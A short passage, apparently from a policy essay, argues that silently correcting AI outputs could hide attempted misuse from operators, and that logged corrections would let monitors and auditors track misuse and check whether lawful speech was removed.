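Silent correction can also hide attempted misuse from the operator. For biological risks, OpenAI combines its monitor's findings with human review and suspends some accounts that repeatedly misuse the service. An operator who corrected outputs instead of blocking them would have to record the corrections to keep track of attempted misuse. An outside auditor with access to those records, the test and its threshold could check whether the sampler was removing lawful speech.
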